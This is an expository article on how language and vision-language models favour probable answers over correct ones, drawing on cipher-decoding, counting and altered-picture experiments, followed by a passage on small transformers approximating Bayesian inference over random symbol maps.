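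The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 25 combinations of the five models and these five tasks. The exceptions were Claude 3 on acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on the shift cipher, where Gemini scored 0% throughout and so could not do worse.

Familiarity with the coded forms of common words can't fully explain why the models did better on more probable answers. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the training data probably contained *time* in code more often than *emit*. That would be a difference in likelihood, which could produce the effect without an output prior. But the shuffled sentences contain the same words as the unshuffled ones they came from, and both GPT models did better as the answers became more probable. Familiarity with coded words also can't explain the results on reversal, which involves no code.

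Article swapping is harder to interpret because the input and the answer share nearly all their words, so an improbable answer comes with an improbable input. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues therefore tested four versions of the task, all based on ordinary sentences, in which either the input or the answer was ungrammatical. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% on the two versions with grammatical answers, and 57% and 5% on the two with grammatical inputs. The probability of the answer seems to matter more than that of the input, although the gap between 57% and 5% shows that something else matters too.

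When counting the words in lists of 1 to 100 words, the models were often most accurate at multiples of ten, which are also the numbers people write most. For GPT-4, the absolute correlation between accuracy and a number's frequency in web text was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the number's size. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Llama 3 was the only model whose accuracy did not correlate more strongly with frequency than with size.

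Size and frequency are hard to separate, since small numbers are both easier to count to and more common. The 2023 version controls for size by comparing unusually frequent numbers with the numbers one and two places away on either side, which have the same average size. Accuracy was much higher on the frequent numbers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 for a list of 29.

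### Rare inputs and rare tasks

From the same argument, McCoy and colleagues predicted that an improbable answer, an improbable input and a rare task would have different effects. The prior probability of the answer can influence the result whenever the model is at all unsure, which is nearly always. An improbable input should reduce accuracy only if it makes the likelihood harder to estimate. Networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones, so this should happen only when the model needs to have learned something about that particular input. A rare task should reduce accuracy more often, because applying a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar way is a harder kind of generalisation.

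In most of the tasks, the probability of the input made little or no difference to accuracy. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones, a small but significant effect. The large exception was a task asking for public figures' birthdays. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least. A name doesn't determine a birthday, so an ideal observer that had never learned the date would also have to guess. These errors come from missing knowledge, unlike errors in decoding a message that contains everything needed to decode it.

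Another comparison in the 2023 version supports the view that inputs have a weaker effect than outputs. Encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and encoded only 21%. McCoy and colleagues attribute this gap to the improbable output that encoding requires.

GPT-4's lower score on writing coded sentences may instead be due to their length. A coded sentence took about 46 tokens to write and a plain one about 20, and a sentence counted as correct only if it matched exactly. If GPT-4 had the same chance of an error on every token, a score of 51% over 20 tokens would fall to about 20% over 46, close to its actual score. Reversal is a fairer comparison because the sentence has about 20 tokens in either direction. On that task, GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was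 the ordinary sentence and 86% when it was the reversed one. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%.

Task frequency had a much larger effect. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it appears over 100 times as often as a shift of 12 in a large collection of web text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded it significantly better than a shift of 12. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% on each of the other 22. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82%, 2% and 76% on shifts of 1, 2 and 3, so the difficulty can't come from the amount of counting along the alphabet. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its scores still had a peak at 13.

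How often a shift appears in text doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy at decoding it. The model did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, although 13 is by far the most common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the collection they searched. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, while a shift of 13 appears mostly in forums.

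Other pairs of tasks had the same answers, so the output prior can't explain differences in accuracy between them. For example, the first letters of one list of words spell *RESPOND*, as do the second letters of another list. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters.

Sorting provided a check on whether the rarer task was simply harder. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists when asked for alphabetical order and 32% when asked for reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, it scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order wasn't difficult in itself.

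Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 were exceptions. Llama 3 was only slightly better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, and the difference was not significant. Gemini 1.0 did badly at both.

In the *chanted* example, a rare task makes misreading more likely, and an improbable answer means the evidence has to overcome longer odds. The two effects should therefore interact. The probability of the answer shouldn't affect a model that reads perfectly, and a model that can't read at all should fail on nearly everything. The effect of answer probability should be easiest to see between these extremes. McCoy and colleagues looked there, using tasks that the models could do some of the time, and claimed only that some answers and tasks are harder for the models than others.

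They also acknowledge that next-word prediction may not be the only cause. Any system that models the probabilities of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. All five models were trained mainly on next-word prediction, so the experiments can't separate its effect from those of other training methods.

### Letters and tokens

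Language models receive text as tokens, so they don't see individual letters directly, but this probably isn't why they found ciphers hard. When McCoy and colleagues asked the models to spell 1,000 single-token words, GPT-4 got 99.9% right in the 2023 version, and its one mistake was an e in place of the a in *backend*. GPT-3.5 got 99.8%, once hyphens between the letters were allowed.

The check shows that the models had information about spelling, but McCoy and colleagues concede that this information may have been harder to use than letters listed one by one. The check also used ordinary words, such as *backend*. A coded sentence splits into more than twice as many tokens as the original, and many of those tokens are fragments that rarely appear in other text. A model that spells ordinary words correctly may still misread these fragments.

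Tokenisation may therefore have lowered all the cipher scores, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between probable and improbable answers. The answers in the three sets had equal numbers of tokens, and the coded inputs had nearly equal numbers. The gap also appeared in reversal and article swapping, which require a model to move whole words but not to process their individual letters.

Other changes in how a question is written do affect accuracy. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the prompt gave them in digits, but only 17% of the time when it spelled them out in words with alternating capitals, as in *tWo HuNdReD*. The correct product is the same in both cases, so this drop is expected if the model represents the problem in an unsuitable way, which can happen alongside a bias towards probable answers.

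### The task's ideal and the training text's ideal

An ideal observer for the cipher knows that the code contains no mistakes and always answers *chanted*. But a language model is trained to predict text written by people, who make mistakes. In a discussion of the post *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one commenter quotes the writer janus, who describes the training objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". An observer that met this standard would make the best possible prediction of what comes next on a page like the one in the prompt, including any mistakes.

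That observer might well answer *changed*. The earlier arithmetic applies, with people's slips in place of the model's misreadings. If one letter in a hundred on pages with coded messages is a slip, and slips are equally likely to produce any wrong letter, *changed* is again the better prediction by about 4 to 1. If the rate is one in a thousand, *chanted* is the better prediction. People usually encode messages with a program, which adds no errors but does encode any typing errors in the original. Typing t for g is an easy mistake because the keys are adjacent.

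Correcting such errors is often useful. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, says one cause is that models imitate undesirable patterns in their training text. McCoy and colleagues cite its finding that models often corrected typos in sentences they were asked to repeat. This breaks the instruction, but many people who paste in a sentence would welcome the correction. McCoy and colleagues expect that people decoding the *owl* sentence would also often write *own*, though they did not test this. They point to an experiment in which people often took *The mother gave the candle the daughter* to mean that the daughter received the candle.

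If the training text had no mistakes, the two ideals would agree about ciphers, because every coded message would come with its exact decoding. An actual model could still get them wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead to errors even with error-free text. A related result about facts, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is that a model that predicts text well should sometimes generate false statements, even under ideal conditions. These include references to articles that don't exist. As with the birthdays, the prompt doesn't settle the answer, so even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability over several possibilities, which it wouldn't have to do for a cipher if the training text were error-free.

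The possibility of human slips can justify an occasional wrong letter, but not the Hamlet speech. GPT-2 gives a typical news sentence a probability of around 1 in 10²⁵, so even if the quotation had a prior of 1, its advantage over the correct sentence would be only about 10²⁵ to 1. If people get one letter in a hundred wrong, each letter that disagrees with the code lowers the quotation's odds by a factor of 2,475, and eight such letters cancel the advantage. The quotation has far more than eight. It is therefore a bad prediction of what a person would write after the coded message, as well as a wrong decoding.

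The failure on rare shifts also counts against both ideals. The prompt stated the shift and included an example, and a shift of 12 follows the same rule as a shift of 13. People may write fewer messages with a shift of 12, but there is no reason to think they make enough extra mistakes to explain a drop in accuracy from 50% to under 3%. An ideal predictor of web text could learn the rule from the common shifts and apply it to the rare ones.

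For the list of 29 letters, 30 would be the best prediction of human text only if people counting such a list wrote 30 more often than 29. Some people do miscount or round, so an ideal predictor would give 30 some probability. But McCoy and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token at each step, so GPT-4's answer of 30 means it must have given 30 a higher probability than 29.

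## Can the influence of output probability be removed?

A model that answers 30 for a list of 29 letters may have no better estimate, or its network may contain the correct count but output the more common number instead. The first problem calls for a more capable model, while the second may only require changing how the model uses what it has already computed. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by letting models reason before they answer, telling them to ignore their expectations, and training them further.

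### Reasoning before answering

In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 and the other models had to answer immediately. A model can instead write out intermediate steps first, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI trained its o1 model to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on many of the tasks from their previous study.

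On the shift cipher, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4 answering directly. Reasoning raised both scores, but the gap between them grew from 38 points to 45. Percentages are hard to compare near the ends of the scale, so odds are a useful check. The odds of a correct answer were about 7 times as high for the most probable sentences as for the least probable with GPT-4, and about 13 times as high with o1-preview. The sets are small enough that this difference could be chance, but nothing here suggests that reasoning weakened the effect of output probability on this task. The effect also appeared in Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal, although o1-preview did especially well on article swapping.

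However, o1-preview scored nearly the same on the common and rare tasks in each of five pairs. In one pair, it joined the first letters of words (the common task) correctly 100% of the time and the second letters (the rare task) 99.9% of the time. GPT-4 scored 76% and 3%.

However, equal scores near 100% can hide a difference if the task is too easy. The usual remedy for this ceiling effect is a harder task. McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, so that the first letter no longer helps. On these lists, o1-preview was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they used less probable sentences. Shifts of 12 and 13 gave about the same accuracy on the most probable sentences, but a shift of 13 gave higher accuracy on the less probable ones.

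The length of the reasoning is a second measure and, unlike accuracy, has no ceiling at 100%. OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The improbable sentences are no longer than the probable ones, so an exact procedure would not need to take longer on them. The model also used far more tokens on a shift of 12 than on a shift of 13, and on second letters than on first letters, even though its accuracy was almost identical. The other three pairs of tasks showed no such difference in token use.

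McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect the model's answers. The model may drift towards likely text as it writes each step, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and select the one that ends in a plausible answer. They couldn't check either idea because the model's chain of thought is hidden. Researchers can examine these ideas more closely in models that show their steps.

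### Correct steps and wrong answers

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode single seven-letter words, writing down one letter at a time. The answers ranged from common words such as *mariner* to strings such as *xcbrouw*. The study covered all 25 shifts, which made it possible to separate three influences on accuracy:

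- Probability should make likely words easier than unlikely ones.
- Memorisation should help with the shifts that are common in web text, above all 13.
- Noisy reasoning means that each move along the alphabet has some chance of going wrong, so accuracy should fall as the number of moves grows.

GPT-4 showed all three. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. The recovery makes sense if the model takes the shorter way round the alphabet, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter forward by the number of places it should have moved back. Accuracy peaked at a shift of 13 even though that shift needs the most moves, which suggests memorisation. In a single regression, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of moves each had a highly significant effect. Claude 3 and Llama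 3.1 followed similar trends.

The written steps also make it possible to see where probability has its effect. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down with the word it finally gave, for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings at each of two shifts:

| Shift and type of answer | All steps correct | Final answer correct | Correct steps, wrong answer | Faulty steps, correct answer |
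|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| 13, nonsense strings | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense strings | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got every letter right equally often for common words and for nonsense. The difference between 70 and 26 correct answers therefore seems to arise mostly after the steps, when the model turns the letters into a word. (The faulty chains for common words may also have contained fewer wrong letters, which would account for part of it.)

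If errors in the letters are independent, getting all seven right 16% of the time implies an accuracy of about 77% per letter, or an average of between one and two wrong letters per word. An observer that knew its steps were this unreliable, and that expected ordinary words, would be right to repair the errors. On common words with a shift of 13, GPT-4's repairs produced 55 correct answers and spoiled one. If it had copied out the letters it had written, it would have scored 16% instead of 70%. Repairing lowered its accuracy on nonsense strings with a shift of 4, where GPT-4 spoiled 14 correct chains and repaired one.

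With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 19 nonsense strings correctly after faulty steps. An expectation of ordinary words can't explain these correct answers. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model has a second, memorised way of getting from the coded text to the answer for this familiar shift. It apparently has no such method for a shift of 4.

Removing only the output prior would thus have made GPT-4 worse at decoding ordinary words; its steps also needed to be more reliable. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. When the task used sequences of numbers instead of letters, with the same shifts, it was nearly perfect, whereas its step-by-step decoding of letters averaged 32% accuracy. But using numbers both spares the model the work of finding letters in the alphabet and removes the familiar words towards which its answers could drift.

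GPT-4 also had to write the steps down for them to help. When instructed to work out each letter silently and print an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as when it answered directly. Errors in the worked example made little difference. The benefit seems to come from having the letters in the text, where the model can use them to predict its final answer.

### Telling a model to ignore its prior

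Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, examined the internals of a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. When asked to decode *jogjefm* with a shift of one, the model correctly wrote i, n, f, i, d, e, l but then gave the answer as *infield*, so it almost certainly had the information it needed. The correct word, *infidel*, starts with the token *inf*. Llama 3 instead produced the more likely token *in* and continued with *field*.

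Counting and acronyms are harder to judge because the model answers without writing out its work. Zhang and colleagues first added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They then finetuned the model, which means training it further on examples of one task.

| Llama 3 8B | Counting letters | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
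| Finetuned throughout | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Finetuned in one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy at counting rose to more than four times its original level, even though the instruction contains nothing about how many letters are in a list. This is good evidence that Llama 3 could already count many of the lists it had been getting wrong. It is less clear that the instruction works by weakening the prior. An extra sentence may also change how a model does the task, for instance by making it work through the list more carefully. The instruction had almost no effect on the cipher task, although the *infidel* error suggests that the model could produce the right letters.

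Zhang and colleagues examined the model's 32 layers to find out where the prior acts. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. After the last layer, an output stage converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens technique applies that output stage to an earlier layer's list to estimate roughly what the model's answer is at that point.

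To compare these early answers with the prior, they asked Llama 3 to guess the decoded word before it saw any coded text. They ranked thousands of possible first tokens by this guess, ranked them again by each layer's answer to a real question, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For most layers, the correlation was significant and positive on either nearly every question or almost none.

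Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the prior and the correct answer may be separable. But a correlation doesn't show that a layer causes the errors, and their attempts to remove the prior with simple edits to the model failed. Earlier work had identified a single direction in a model's internal numbers that controls whether it relies on the prompt or on what it learned in training. Steering Llama 3 along this direction lowered its scores to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. Removing another direction, linked to the overall frequency of tokens, raised its counting score to 19.8% but lowered its acronym score to 6.7%.

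### What finetuning may have taught the model

Finetuning gave the largest improvements, but they are the hardest to interpret because training can teach a model something new. Zhang and colleagues used between 2,000 and 8,000 examples per task and trained on them 50 times. They made sure that no token in the test answers appeared in the training answers. A model that correctly counts 43 letters in the test, for example, never saw 43 as an answer during finetuning, so it can't have learned to associate that answer with some incidental feature of the question.

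This precaution also revealed a problem with probes, the small networks that researchers commonly train to predict an answer from another network's internal numbers, to find out what information that network contains. When Zhang and colleagues divided the questions at random, their probes were very accurate. When the test answers had not appeared in the probes' training data, accuracy fell steadily during training, from the level of guessing to zero.

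The probe's training explains this. A probe learns a pattern for each answer in its training examples. None of those examples has the answer 43, so training only makes that answer less likely. The failure therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing from Llama 3. The high scores on a random division also don't show that Llama 3 had worked out the answers, because the probe may have learned to do the task itself from the information it received.

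The same doubt applies, in a weaker form, to finetuning. Testing on new answers rules out memorisation, but not a newly learned procedure. Several thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to join initial letters, or to copy the letters from its own steps. Zhang and colleagues accept that finetuning teaches some of the task. To estimate how much, they finetuned Llama 3 to multiply three-digit numbers and to write out a letter a given number of times. The prior should matter little on these two tasks, because nearly all of the correct answers are rare in ordinary text, so it should not strongly favour one over another. Finetuning helped on both, but much less than on counting, ciphers and acronyms.

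They conclude that finetuning must have reduced the influence of the prior on the other three tasks. This argument depends on the control tasks being about as easy to learn as those three. Multiplication is a poor match for joining initial letters because it takes many more operations, which alone might explain a smaller improvement. Writing out letters is a much better match for counting them. A stricter test would keep the procedure the same and vary only the probability of the answers, as the cipher experiments did.

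The pattern of errors is better evidence that finetuning can reduce the influence of output probability. Before finetuning, Llama 3 counted accurately mainly when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and most numbers never appeared among its answers. After finetuning, accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead declined as the lists got longer. The remaining errors look like ordinary miscounting. Llama 3 therefore seems to have had two separate problems, a preference for common numbers and a limited ability to count long lists, and finetuning largely removed the first.

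The evidence that the model failed to use information it had is even stronger for the cipher, because the model's own text can contain the correct letters. Training raised accuracy on one task from 32% to 99%, but Zhang and colleagues trained separately for each task and don't show that a model finetuned to count also stops favouring common words. Their results concern one small model, and o1-preview dates from 2024, so neither study describes how well current systems handle text. Work on pictures covers much newer models.

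### Counting legs in altered pictures

A vision-language model answers questions about images by using a vision encoder to convert the picture into numbers, from which a language model writes the answer. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed such models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, including 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five (*Vision Language Models are Biased*). The picture determines the number of legs, just as a coded message determines its decoding, but the usual number is a far more probable answer.

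Vo and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about a sample of unaltered images correctly. Their accuracy averaged 2.12% on the altered animals and 17.05% across seven kinds of image, which also included logos, flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Across those seven kinds, 75.7% of answers matched what is usually true of the subject. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

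Image generators have a similar bias. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four, so people had to check every picture in the test.

Models can also get the expected answer from the input rather than from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues also made grids in which the number of shapes per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the shapes in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their errors matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. The grids were new, so the models had inferred the pattern from the picture.

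Some evidence suggests that the models had the visual information. A probe trained on the output of vision encoders counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. This suggests that the encoders' output contains enough information to count the legs, though given what Zhang and colleagues found, it doesn't show that the models had counted them. Removing the background of the pictures also raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, although it added no evidence about the object.

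Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Among the models that reason, accuracy rose to about 40% as the chain of reasoning grew longer, then declined. o3 used no reasoning in 36% of cases. With tools for cropping and enlarging images, o4-mini became more accurate the longer it worked, but it used the tools on only 30% of questions, and its overall score rose by two points.

### Newer models

Scores on this test have since risen substantially. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 21.7% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, 30.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.0% for the company's own Seed1.8. It also lists 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Vo and colleagues report 16.0% for that model on counting, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

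A higher score on a published test may not carry over to new pictures. Lan and colleagues made 100 new images of objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 26% on these, GPT-5.4 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 17%, Grok 4.3 16% and Qwen 3.5 27B 14%. These scores are much too low as estimates of the models' accuracy on altered pictures in general, because they kept only images that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. They also told the models to answer without explanation and allowed them only a few tokens.

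*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, without selecting the pictures by difficulty. The numbers were mostly kept small to make counting easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose among four answers with their reasoning switched off. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. A majority vote among 25 people was correct on 97.5% of the altered pictures, though voting hides individual mistakes.

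On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers were the normal number. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models must be favouring what they know over what they see, because errors from bad counting alone would be spread over many numbers. But poor vision could produce the same pattern. When the evidence is weak, as with a misread cipher, an observer should rely on its prior, so one that can't make out a dog's fifth leg should answer four.

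Warning the model about the pictures is a better test. Suppose that one picture of a dog in 10,000 shows five legs, and that the evidence a model gets from a particular picture favours five over four by 1,000 to 1. Four is still the better answer, by 10 to 1. If the model is then told that half of the pictures have been altered to show five legs, the same evidence should make it answer five, by 1,000 to 1. A warning should therefore greatly improve the answers of a model that sees well but has a strong prior, and should help a model that sees badly much less.

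Alzahrani and colleagues tried to remove the influence of output probability by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they could see. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Either the models got only weak visual evidence of the extra parts, or the warning hardly changed their priors. The instruction had a far larger effect on Llama 3's counting and acronym tasks, where the evidence was text that the model could read reliably.

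Other changes also gave small improvements:

- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points.
- Letting four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families reason first added 3.8 points.
- Increasing the weight that 14 open models gave to the relevant part of the picture added 3.3 points, using the best of 12 settings for each model.

The last of these adds no new information, so its gains show that the models had some visual evidence they weren't using. But even with settings chosen for the best result, it recovers only a small part of the 42-point gap. The rest may be due to poor vision or to a bias this method is too crude to remove.

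*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) separates vision from counting by giving models the same diagrams either as pictures or as text. Two reasoning models counted much better with a larger reasoning budget when given the text, but their accuracy with the pictures stayed near its minimum at every budget. Part of the improvement with text came from the larger model running out of tokens less often, on 23% of questions with the largest budget compared with 79% with the smallest. Still, the contrast suggests why reasoning helped o1-preview more than it has helped models that look at pictures. A chain of thought can list and check every letter of a coded message, but it can't recover a detail that the model failed to see.

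None of these studies shows how the strongest models of late 2026 handle altered pictures when they are allowed to reason. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are among the newest models tested, and Alzahrani and colleagues tested reasoning only on smaller open models.

Examples in the prompt might help even if a warning does not. An ideal observer would treat several altered animals, shown with their correct counts, as evidence that the next animal may be altered too. Vo and colleagues found that such examples didn't help the models they tested, and some of the reasoning models produced text questioning whether the examples were valid. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports more success, in experiments that include animals with altered numbers of legs.

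## Small transformers inferring one-to-one rules

Nobody can calculate the ideal answer to most questions people ask a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which prior its training text supports. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. They then know every hypothesis and its prior, so they can compare the network's probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones. In the tasks below, the network sees some inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for another input, without being told the rule.

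Most of these networks are transformers, the type used in nearly all current language models. At each position in a sequence, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to find relevant earlier positions and copy information from them.

### Why training on random tasks favours Bayesian predictions

Each training sequence consists of inputs and outputs that follow a new rule drawn from the prior. The network assigns a probability to each possible next output. It is trained with the same loss as language models, cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability of the correct output. Because the rule changes with each sequence, the network can't rely on memorising one rule and has to learn to use the examples in the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

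The 25 rules modulo 5 illustrate which predictions lower this loss. Suppose the computer draws rules from the uneven prior used earlier, which favours constant rules. Among sequences that begin with f(1) = 3, the next label f(2) is then 3 in 90% of cases and each of the other four values in 2.5%. A Bayesian who has seen f(1) = 3 would give exactly these probabilities. A network that also gives them has an average loss of 0.67 bits on f(2), while one that gives 50% to 3 and 12.5% to each of the other values has an average loss of 1.20 bits.

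In general, for any examples and any new input,

average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q).

Here p is the Bayesian predictive distribution and q is the network's. H(p) is the entropy of p, the average surprise that remains even for the ideal observer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, H is 0.67 bits and D is 0.53 bits. The network can't change H, so it can lower the loss only by bringing its predictions closer to the Bayesian ones.

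Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* that a network trained on sampled sets of examples makes the exact Bayesian predictions when it reaches the lowest possible loss, provided that some setting of its weights can produce them. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find that setting. It also guarantees little about sequences that training rarely or never produces, because errors on them add almost nothing to the average loss.

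### Random maps on 20 symbols

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested how close a trained transformer comes to the Bayesian ideal observer. Each sequence followed a new one-to-one map on 20 symbols, so no two inputs shared an output. There are 20! such maps (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸), all equally likely. Training used 150,000 batches of 64 sequences, which covered about one map in 250 billion, so the transformer couldn't have memorised the maps.

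If an input has already appeared in the sequence, every map in the consistent set gives it the same output. If the input is new, its output can be any symbol not yet used as an output. Each of those symbols is the output under the same number of maps in the consistent set, so the ideal observer gives them equal probabilities. With V symbols and k − 1 different pairs already seen, V − k + 1 outputs remain, and the entropy is log₂(V − k + 1) bits.

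| Different pairs seen | Possible outputs for a new input | Entropy in bits | Fall after one more pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.32 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | – |

The early pairs remove very little uncertainty about a new input, because each rules out just one of many outputs. The entropy falls by one bit only at the last step, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it does so with every pair.

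The transformer had 2.67 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. The entropy of its predictions, averaged over 2,000 maps it had not seen, was within 0.003 bits of the ideal.

A network can have the correct entropy and still be wrong. After ten pairs, ten outputs are used and ten are unused, so a network that spread its probability evenly over the used outputs would have the correct entropy of 3.32 bits but would always be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the divergence between the full distributions. It was 0.00082 nats for new inputs (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and below 0.000001 nats for repeated inputs. Another of their measures implies that the network gave the determined answer an average probability of more than 99.99%.

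The network thus came closest to the ideal observer on repeated inputs, where the prior makes no difference. For a repeated input, it only has to find the earlier pair and copy its output. For a new input, it must also have learned that all maps are equally likely, and it must divide its probability evenly among several outputs.

This near-perfect score on determined answers is far better than GPT-4's results with ciphers, but the map task lacks the feature that seemed to cause GPT-4's errors. All 20 symbols are equally common as outputs, so their frequencies don't favor any one of them. The experiment shows that a small transformer can make a determined answer almost certain under these conditions, but not whether it would still do so if some outputs were thousands of times as common as others.

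### Which architectures learn the maps

Agarwal and colleagues trained three other kinds of network on the same task. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.007 bits.

| Architecture | Access to earlier pairs | Average entropy error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention to any earlier position | 0.007 |
| LSTM | A running memory, updated after each symbol | 0.009 |
| Mamba | A running memory with a more flexible update | 0.010 |
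| MLP | The whole sequence at once, with no attention or memory | 1.85 |

Attention is therefore not essential for this task. To handle new inputs, a network only has to track which of the 20 outputs have appeared, and a running memory can hold that.

The MLP's score suggests that it learned nothing from the pairs. The score also helps settle whether inputs repeat within a sequence, since the paper states that they never do but reports results for repeated inputs. A network that ignores the pairs and always spreads its probability evenly over the 20 symbols would have an average error of 1.11 bits if the 19 inputs in a sequence were all different. If the inputs were drawn at random with repeats allowed, its average error would be 1.85 bits, the same as the MLP's. The sequences therefore probably contained repeats, and the other networks probably trained on them.

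In a separate recall task, the networks received 16 pairs of symbols, drawn from much larger sets of 256, and had to give the partner of one symbol. The transformer scored 100%, Mamba 97.8% after longer training, and the LSTM 0.5%, which is about chance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an LSTM can accumulate evidence but did not learn to retrieve a stored item by its content. But the map task also requires this kind of retrieval when an input repeats, and the LSTM did very well there. The larger sets of symbols, or the much smaller number of training sequences (50,000), may explain its failure at recall. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what each architecture achieved under standard training, not what it could ever do.

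### A rotation or an arbitrary map?

In the first experiment, every map was equally likely, so the pairs never revealed a pattern. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) added a possible pattern in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. They used 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. Each sequence was equally likely to use a rotation, which adds the same number to every input modulo 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one map. All the inputs in a sequence were different.

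The ideal observer has to infer which kind of map it is seeing. There are only 16 rotations, and the first pair determines which one is possible. So if the pairs fit a rotation, their joint probability under the rotation hypothesis is 1/16, regardless of the number of pairs. Under the arbitrary hypothesis, the first output has a probability of 1/16, the second 1/15, the third 1/14 and so on, and their joint probability is the product of these. The two kinds of map have equal priors, so the posterior depends only on the ratio of the two joint probabilities.

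| Pairs that fit a rotation | Probability if a rotation | Probability if arbitrary | Ratio | Posterior of a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/240 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/3,360 | 210 | 0.995 |

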